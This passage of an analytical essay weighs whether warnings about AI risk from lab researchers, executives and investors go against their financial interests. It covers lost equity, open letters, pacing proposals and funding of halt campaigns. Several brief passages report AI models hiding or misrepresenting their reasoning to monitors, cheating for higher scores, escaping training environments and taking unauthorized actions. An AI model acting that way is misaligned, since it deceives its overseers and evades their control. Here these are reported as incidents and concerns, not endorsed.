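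Piper published her report in May 2024, and OpenAI retreated within days. Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that he also said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. Piper cast doubt on his claim not to have known in a second article, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, after finding his signature on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers over employees' shares. OpenAI said it would drop the provision from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it.

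OpenAI's denial and Kokotajlo's account of giving up his shares could both be true, though Futurism wrote that they seemed to conflict. OpenAI may have had the power to cancel the shares but not yet used it. If so, and if the company then kept its promise, Kokotajlo lost none of his vested shares, and speaking out did not cost him $1.7 million.

The loss he expected in April, though, is better evidence of his motive than what he finally lost. If he had thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would back down, his expected loss would have been $850,000. But few outsiders knew about the terms then, so he had little reason to expect a public outcry to save his shares.

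If Kokotajlo still has his OpenAI equity, it has probably made him much richer. OpenAI was worth some $80 billion in May 2024, according to a copy of Piper's second article on the website North County Cruisers. By September 2026 it was reportedly hoping to list at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That would be more than twelve times as much, although each share now represents a smaller part of the company because OpenAI has issued new ones. If he has kept his equity, his more recent criticism of OpenAI has put more of his money at risk than his refusal to sign did.

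### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He therefore kept none of his shares, but what he gave up is harder to value because neither he nor Anthropic has published the size of the grant in money.

OpenAI's stock awards give a rough idea of the scale. They averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*. If Anthropic had promised Coxon that much a year for four years, with the first six months' worth due in November, he would have collected $750,000 by waiting two months. He would have had to stay until 2030 to collect the full $6 million.

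People who stress that he left two months early are referring to the $750,000, while those who say he gave up millions are probably counting shares he could have earned only by staying for years. If he had a 25% chance of leaving each year, the $6 million is again worth roughly $3 million. All these figures are too low if Anthropic's share price has risen since he joined. Nolan reported that the company might go public at close to $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in May 2026.

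Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. They may be worth a lot, which would make losing the Anthropic grant easier to bear.

The OpenAI shares also give him a financial reason to keep quiet, because their price would probably fall if governments slowed down AI. He criticised both companies, which counts against the cynical reading that he attacked Anthropic to help its main competitor. In one respect he was harsher about OpenAI, writing that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well.

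Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon did not have to give anything up to speak freely. Hubinger publicly supported parts of his warning while still working at Anthropic, and Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, did too. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon could probably have said something similar and kept his job, at least until November. What he gave up by leaving is therefore evidence that he no longer wanted to help build the technology, or that he thought people would listen more to someone who had left. He would have given up just as much if he had feared AI all along, as Goertzel argues he had.

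The departing researcher admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which weakened his case against the company. Courts tend to trust statements that hurt the speaker's own position, and by that reasoning his admission deserves more trust than his criticisms. It also makes it less likely that he left because of a grudge.

By November Coxon sounded more hostile. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) quotes his talk at Stanford University, where he said frontier labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave en masse. He might have meant that a company can follow its safety procedures and still go too fast. But he was campaigning by then, which gave him more reason to make such a charge than to admit that his old employer had behaved well so far.

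At Stanford he asked for a 5% limit on the share of AI computing that goes into training new models, enforced by an international body that would monitor chips. The limit would bind OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it could cost him money. Because the restraint would be coordinated, it would hurt each lab less than stopping alone.

### Departures with no published price

Geoffrey Hinton is probably the most famous person to have left a lab over the dangers of AI, but he may have given up the least relative to his wealth. Google bought his small company in 2013 for $44 million. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he took 40% of the price, or about $17.6 million before tax. He left ten years later at 75 and gave his age as one of his reasons. Mills notes that researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years and that their shares had presumably vested.

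Hinton did not accuse his former employer either. He said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He told the *New York Times* that labs should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them, advice that would have hurt Google if it had followed it. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work. Few scientists find that easy to say, although American courts would not treat it as a statement against interest merely because it hurt his pride. His warning carries weight mostly because he knows the subject, and what he gave up adds very little.

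Joe Benton's departure is closer to Coxon's. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any human. He doesn't mention shares. If he had worked at Anthropic for more than six months, he probably kept some shares and gave up the rest. Jobs that involve judging labs sometimes require people to sell or donate their lab shares, which could add to the cost of leaving or simply turn the shares into cash.

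Benton asked for less than Coxon did. He wanted labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report safety incidents and submit to independent assessments. He also thought that holding progress at its present pace "could be a win". His next employer, METR, carries out independent assessments and would have more work if labs had to submit to them. His request therefore adds less to his credibility than his decision to leave does, though he may well have chosen METR because he already thought assessments were important.

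The two departures of February 2026 fit less well into a list of warnings about catastrophe. Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the world is in peril". But in his resignation letter he attributed the peril to a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name anything Anthropic had done wrong. He did not call for a pause or a law, and he said he hoped to take a degree in poetry.

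In an essay for the *New York Times*, Zoë Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. She suggested that profits from business customers might pay for free access, or that an independent body might control the data.

Hitzig's warning went against OpenAI's interest because the company wanted the revenue. It is evidence that researchers will publicly oppose a lab that pays them, but not that they expect AI to kill anyone. *Entrepreneur* groups her and Sharma with two co-founders who left Elon Musk's xAI in the same week, as part of a wave of staff raising alarms, but not all four warned of extinction.

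### Leaving to start a company or a fund

Other researchers who worried about advanced AI left OpenAI and did very well. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had co-led the team that was looking for ways to control superhuman AI. He voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and left the following May. A month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months and was valued at $32 billion by spring 2025. As of January 2025 he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, according to Nolan (2025).

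Self-interest would easily explain his conduct, since a founder has little to gain by frightening investors or quarrelling with a former employer. But his conduct would also make sense if he sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that he could build it more safely than others. When he left, he gave no warning that went against his own interests, so his departure doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

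OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information, although he said the document in question contained nothing confidential. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that he had earlier written a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. In June 2024 he published a long essay predicting that AI could match human researchers within a few years. He also founded an investment fund based on that outlook, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

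Aschenbrenner's essay is a better example of someone making money from dramatic claims about AI than any of the six resignations. It described both the dangers and the opportunities, and showed investors why they might want him to manage their money. Yet he too seems to have given up money to stay free to speak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had offered him shares worth close to $1 million if he signed its exit agreement, and that he refused. His fund may since have made that loss trivial, but he could not have been sure it would in the weeks after his dismissal.

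A few chosen cases don't show what usually happens to researchers who leave AI labs because they are worried. A critic can cite Sutskever and Aschenbrenner to make leaving look like a good career move, and a defender can answer with Kokotajlo and Coxon, whose departures look like sacrifices. If most people who left could expect to raise a fortune, resigning would be weak evidence of sincerity, even for those who ended up with nothing.

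### Those who left quietly

Most people who leave a company never explain why in public. At OpenAI this silence was hard to interpret before May 2024, because the company could punish former employees for speaking. Piper observed in her first article that "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". A former employee who said nothing might have had no complaint, or might have had several and kept quiet to avoid losing shares worth several million dollars.

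William Saunders, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. By June, after OpenAI had withdrawn the threat, he was criticising the company in the *New York Times*, saying he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. The end of the threat may not have been his only reason for speaking, but his earlier silence clearly did not mean he was content.

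Other people speak after a delay. Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 and waited until January to say that the race to build advanced AI was a "very risky gamble". Benton had planned to explain his departure "at some point", and did so after two weeks because Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. His statement and Coxon's are therefore not fully independent, and a count of protests in the first week of September would have missed his.

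Even a complete list of public protests would be hard to interpret without the total number of people who left. Suppose six people leave a lab and warn the public about it, and that 1% of leavers would give such a warning even if nobody there was afraid, perhaps out of resentment or a wish for attention. If 60 people left in all, we would expect 0.6 such warnings, so six would be strong evidence that some of the fear is real. If 600 people left, we would expect six anyway, so the warnings would be almost no evidence of real fear.

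The labs do not routinely publish how many researchers leave, let alone the reasons they give. Counting only the famous cases could mislead in either direction, because it omits both the many people who left for ordinary reasons and those who were afraid and kept quiet to protect their shares, their friendships or their chances of another job.

The closest thing to a proper count is Kokotajlo's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on long-term AI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. If a sixth of such a group would normally leave over that period, we would expect five departures, but there were about 14.

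Something was probably driving them away, though not necessarily fear of a catastrophe. OpenAI had dissolved the team that Sutskever and Leike led, and was focusing more on products. Researchers might have left because their work had lost support or because a rival offered better conditions. Kokotajlo suspected that many of them agreed with him that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building, but he could not speak for all of them. The co-founder John Schulman, who was on Goldman's list, moved to Anthropic to focus on alignment research, but said that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

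## What employees' open letters ask of their employers

Many more lab employees have signed open letters than have resigned in protest. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice, because signatories normally keep their jobs and shares. The evidence of motive in a letter therefore comes mainly from what it requests. A request goes against the employer's interest only if granting it would leave the employer worse off, and some of what staff have asked for would do a lab almost no harm.

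| Kind of request | Example | What it would cost the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff may criticise the company in public | Embarrassment, perhaps stricter rules later |
| Tools for coordinated restraint | Governments find ways to check what each lab is training | Very little until someone uses the tools |
| Coordinated restraint | Every leading lab waits before using a new model for research | Slower growth, but no ground lost to rivals who obey |
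| Unilateral restraint | One lab stops training larger models | Slower growth and ground lost to rivals |

The order is rough, since one damaging disclosure could hurt a company more than a short pause. The scale measures what a lab would lose, so a request that ranks low on it can still make people safer.

### The right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to let their staff speak more freely. It was published in June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel former employees' shares. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name.

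The signatories argued that the labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling the public. Whistleblower laws don't help much because they mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal to take.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested shares. It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would also let them raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

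The last principle would burden a lab the most, because the lab would sometimes have to tolerate an employee revealing real secrets. The signatories softened it by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should try it first. OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle in May. None of the four principles would stop a lab from training anything, so the letter belongs at the disclosure end of the scale.

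The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" was clearly an act of dissent. Its signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which nobody would write to please an employer. All the serving OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that they expected trouble if their managers found out.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate about the risks and already had an anonymous hotline. Lawmakers gave the signatories more of what they wanted. California's Senate Bill 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the gravest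 risks, and not if they go to a newspaper. California adopted much of the second principle but little of the third or fourth. Anthropic supported the bill, so it presumably did not expect these duties to hurt it much. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

The labs were slower to promise to tell the public themselves when something went wrong. In September 2026, more than two years after the letter, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. He wanted one, and said other labs lacked one too.

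### The statement on pacing

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had 1,134 names when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,171 by the end of the month. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack the week before the letter appeared.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) thought that labs might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the government to make sure that development could be slowed later if necessary, but, as Stan points out, they did not call for it to stop.

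The employees ask for tools for coordinated restraint, and a lab would lose almost nothing if the government agreed. The labs could keep training while somebody worked out how to check what companies in several countries are training. If governments eventually used the tools, they would restrain a lab's rivals too, and both labs in the two-company race would prefer that to racing. A company that wanted to avoid restraint could even delay it by supporting years of research into the tools.

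The statement is also hard to treat as dissent because of who signed it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Both companies officially endorsed the statement. An engineer who adds her name below her chief executive's isn't defying her employer, and she may even feel some pressure to sign.

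As an invented example, suppose that when managers oppose a letter, 25% of worried employees sign it and 5% of unworried ones do. A worried employee is then five times as likely to sign as an unworried one. If the chief executive signs first, perhaps 75% of worried employees follow, but so do 30% of unworried ones. Many more people sign, but worried employees are now only 2.5 times as likely to sign as unworried ones. We may therefore learn less about each signer from a long list headed by the chief executive than from a short list signed against managers' wishes.

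Signatures from Meta and Google employees are somewhat more informative about motive, because those companies did not endorse the statement in the same way. Meta declined to comment and Google had not replied when CNN published its report, which ABC11 carried as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer had both signed, which gave ordinary employees there some protection.

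The leaders' signatures show that the labs share a concern, which signatures from dissenting employees could not. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that each lab knows the others are worried, knows that they know it is worried too, and so on. This cannot stop a lab from racing, but it makes proposing a pact less awkward because nobody has to be the first to admit wanting one. Schulman went slightly further than the statement, in that he also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves without waiting for the US government.

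Critics can also cite the signatures if these leaders later oppose the tools. Anthropic itself soon cited the signatures of its senior leaders and many employees in a post about its own security incidents, and promised to say more about how it would contribute (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Some employees went beyond the joint text in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." He also wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and he did not ask OpenAI to do so.

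### Warnings from people who stayed

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, supported Jacob Coxon's warning and spoke more bluntly than the July signatories had. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence could hurt it with customers and the investors it was then courting. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best", the kind of friendly remark that Justice O'Connor would have separated from the damaging one.

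Neither man asked Anthropic to do anything in the posts that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted, so the posts don't fit on the scale of requests. Later that month, Hubinger did write that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But he was quoting an essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace, so by then he was agreeing with his chief executive.

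Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, senior employees might be more concerned because they see the most capable unreleased models. But senior people at Anthropic also tend to have joined early, when few people would have chosen the company unless they strongly feared AI. They probably own more shares too. His observation is consistent with sincere belief, with selection and even, if alarm raises the share price, with financial interest.

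Coxon's remark about his former superiors is harder to reconcile with the company version of the interest explanation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Executives who were inflating the danger for profit would sound more afraid in public than in private. This is one man's testimony, and he gave it while arguing a case. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the labs had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months, which lends his account some support, though people choose their words with reporters too.

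Some insiders have since asked for more. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, but others said the companies should stop training new models entirely.

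Of everything current employees have requested, stopping entirely would hurt their employers most, especially if only one company did it. Some employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This doesn't fit easily with what Marks said about seniority. Perhaps Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant the people who set budgets, or perhaps the two companies differ.

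The sources were anonymous, and it is not clear how many of them wanted training to stop. Mills also describes the idea of keeping frontier models for internal use, which might suit a lab well. The lab would lose sales of the model itself, but it could sell products made with the model's help and keep using it for research that rivals could not match. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins during training.

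### Anthropic's six-week delay

By then both companies had slowed parts of their own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended some training environments while it added live monitoring and strengthened the enclosures in which it tests models. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called such changes a good first step. He told Fortune that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

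In September, Amodei set out a plan for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that Hubinger endorsed. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because OpenAI's escaped models had shown what a badly aligned group of AI agents might do if it were more capable. He committed Anthropic to one immediate step, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The other steps needed agreement among companies in democratic countries and then with governments such as China's. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give safety researchers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account most of the plan would not cost Anthropic much.

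His next announcement, on 30 November, was of a delay that would set back only Anthropic. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

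The six-week delay probably postpones danger by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median estimate of only two to three days for its effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can presumably keep improving their methods during the delay and use them once training begins. Lifland's group wants an international slowdown, and a low estimate supports its argument that voluntary delays are not enough. But he also said that the model probably underestimates this effect slightly, which he had no tactical reason to mention.

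The cost to Anthropic is better evidence of motive than the effect on danger. A model that arrives six weeks late earns nothing in those weeks, and customers may try a competitor's. But if research makes up the lost time as quickly as Lifland's model implies, the commercial loss would shrink too. Archimedes, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training. In that case the pause would cost it very little. Another reader replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, who could settle the question better than either reader.

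Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing alone is weak evidence that the company waited until investors had bought their shares, since Amodei wrote only that it had "recently decided" on the delay.

Anthropic has made a smaller commitment that may matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A lab that finished training a model on 1 March could then not use it for this research until the end of April at the earliest, though people and older models could continue the work.

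Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide ranges. The group also assumes that labs keep waiting as the race gets faster, but Anthropic has so far called its own 14-day rule an experiment.

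### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented these limits as a way to keep people in charge of their future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

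They also pointed to a sacrifice OpenAI had already made. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, the company paused training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". This was unilateral restraint, but continuing might also have hurt the company, as it might have after the Hugging Face hack.

Pachocki had written in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He suggested defining the limits in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

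OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The models' loss on this code was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is like going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely code fragments at each step to a choice among 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could monitor its models well enough.

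Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, say who would check it or set a penalty for breaking it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a harsh judgment of an opening proposal, but without those details nobody can tell what OpenAI would have to give up.

Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. He then explained that loss would make a poor limit by itself because each lab tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 may mean different things at different labs. A lab could also game the measure, for instance by testing on code that is harder to predict.

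Loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index of general capability that Kaplan used. A limit on loss would have applied equally to both. Kaplan also warned that if labs could not improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The insiders who spoke to Mills partly support this, since they blamed reinforcement learning for teaching models to cheat for higher scores.

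Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, but that doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1. If two models with the same loss can differ so much in ability, a limit based on loss alone will miss some of the danger.

### Whether each proposal suits the company that made it

OpenAI's proposal would suit OpenAI in several ways. The company has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, so it knows better than anyone where a given limit would fall on its own curve. It would do its own scoring on code that outsiders cannot see. Reinforcement learning, which made o1 so much stronger than GPT-4o, would remain unrestricted unless the labs added a second measure. But Pachocki allowed for other measurements alongside loss, and the first limit might still be strict.

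Publishing the figures, however, went slightly against OpenAI's interest. Pachocki accepted that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Even Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Altman and Brockman say they want shared limits because a cautious lab would otherwise fall behind, which is true of the two-company race whatever their motives.

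Anthropic's proposals suit the company in a different way, because it already does some of what it wants the law to require. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and adopted a short waiting period, so a law would mostly force its rivals to catch up. Each lab has also offered the public numbers it was already collecting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

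Parts of Amodei's outline for a law could hurt Anthropic badly, though. He wants the government to be able to block both a model's release and its training inside a company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would let states pass stricter rules than Washington's, and he would not let companies escape liability merely by obeying the law. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would ask for one weak national law and immunity for those who follow it. Power in Washington was also about to shift after the November elections, and Democrats were calling for new restrictions. Congress was therefore more likely to grant these powers than it had been in September, so asking for them carried more risk for Anthropic.

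Amodei will not support a pause. He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He also argues that a responsible lab can push its rivals to adopt better practices by attracting recruits and customers, and that this works best if the lab is in the lead. This argument is convenient for Anthropic because it makes commercial success part of the safety plan.

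Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a lab that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has less reason to push for first place if it can improve its rivals' standards from second, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the extra speed.

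Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping unilaterally would be the most expensive form of restraint on the scale, but the promise requires nothing of the company until his opinion changes. The promise would be stronger if he said in advance what evidence would change his mind and let the evaluators now working inside the company judge whether that evidence had appeared.

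## Organisations that call for a halt and the people who fund them

Amodei will not support a pause, but several non-profit groups campaign for one. They sell no AI, so a halt would not cost them revenue, but it could cost some of their donors a great deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic. If a group funded by such a donor demands a halt, it is demanding something that would probably reduce the value of the donor's investment.

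### What the campaigns want and who pays for them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to stop the development of AI that surpasses people. ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and asks for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to make them safe.

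In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. The later demand has no end date, and nobody can meet its conditions today. But it is milder in one respect, since a lab could obey it and keep training larger models until they came close to superintelligence, whereas PauseAI's treaty would affect the leading labs at once.

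In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute its largest known gift, digital coins with a market value of about $665 million. His fortune came from cryptocurrency, so the institute can call for a halt without threatening the source of that gift.

MIRI is a better test of whether a lab's investors will pay for a halt campaign. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it about $7.7 million in 2020, but that grant is poor evidence that they will, because Anthropic did not exist then and MIRI was mainly doing technical research. By December 2025 MIRI was openly campaigning for a halt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, offered to match the first $1.6 million of other people's donations. Tallinn, a large Anthropic shareholder, was therefore helping to pay for a campaign against what Anthropic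 does.

PauseAI and ControlAI are evidence about motive only to the extent that their donors own shares in AI labs. A group funded by people with no such stake may be entirely sincere, but it does not defy its donors by calling for a halt.

### Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Tallinn made his first fortune at Skype. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). He also invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

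In early December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. He said that AI was helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop". Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he would let people keep using current models during a moratorium.

Tallinn would lose $1.8 billion on paper if his remarks lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%. The moratorium itself might cost him much more, because investors were paying largely for future growth. In late November they valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, or about 15 times its annual revenue.

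A critic could reply that Tallinn has chosen the kind of halt that would hurt Anthropic least. The company would keep its customers, save what it now spends on training and still have one of the best models in the world while the law stopped anyone from overtaking it. This is the cartel argument again, and here too the savings might not make up for the lost growth.

Tallinn also called it a step in the right direction when the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. That decision hurt Anthropic and left its rivals free to sell their own models. Under Justice O'Connor's test, his approval of it deserves more trust than his call for a moratorium that would bind everyone.

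The timing also counts slightly in his favour. Anthropic had been a public company for less than three weeks and was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares, so an investor who cared only about the price would have had good reason to say nothing until they had bought them.

His shares could be mission hedging, but his round gave a young lab new money, so if he is right about the danger, his investment may have added to it. He may have thought in 2021 that a careful lab would make the whole field safer, and he may have been wrong. Such a mistake would be a reason to doubt his judgment, but not to think he is exaggerating the danger now for money.

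### Dustin Moskovitz's transfer

Moskovitz helped get Anthropic started and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* article from the day the company went public that calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. He told the newspaper that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down".

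The couple had already transferred the shares to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

The transfer makes his plea harder to attack, because nobody can say he is protecting his own investment. It also means he risks less by making the plea, because he no longer has shares to lose. Any financial sacrifice came when he gave the shares away. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic and of the groups that evaluate it, estimates that the shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Moskovitz and Tuna had promised years earlier to give away most of their wealth, so the transfer may have cost them less than either figure suggests.

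It also matters whether the non-profit kept the shares. If it sold them immediately, Anthropic's fortunes no longer affect it. If it kept them and funds AI safety work, Moskovitz's favourite causes will get less money if Anthropic takes his advice. He would then be arguing against an interest he still cares about, even though none of the money is his. Outsiders cannot tell which is true until someone names the non-profit and publishes its holdings.

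### Whether donors discourage calls for a halt

A donor who owns lab shares can influence the debate by choosing which groups to fund, without asking anyone to lie. Suppose such a donor receives 100 applications, 80 from groups that want to do research or promote regulation and 20 from groups that want a halt. The donor funds 40 of the 80 and 2 of the 20.

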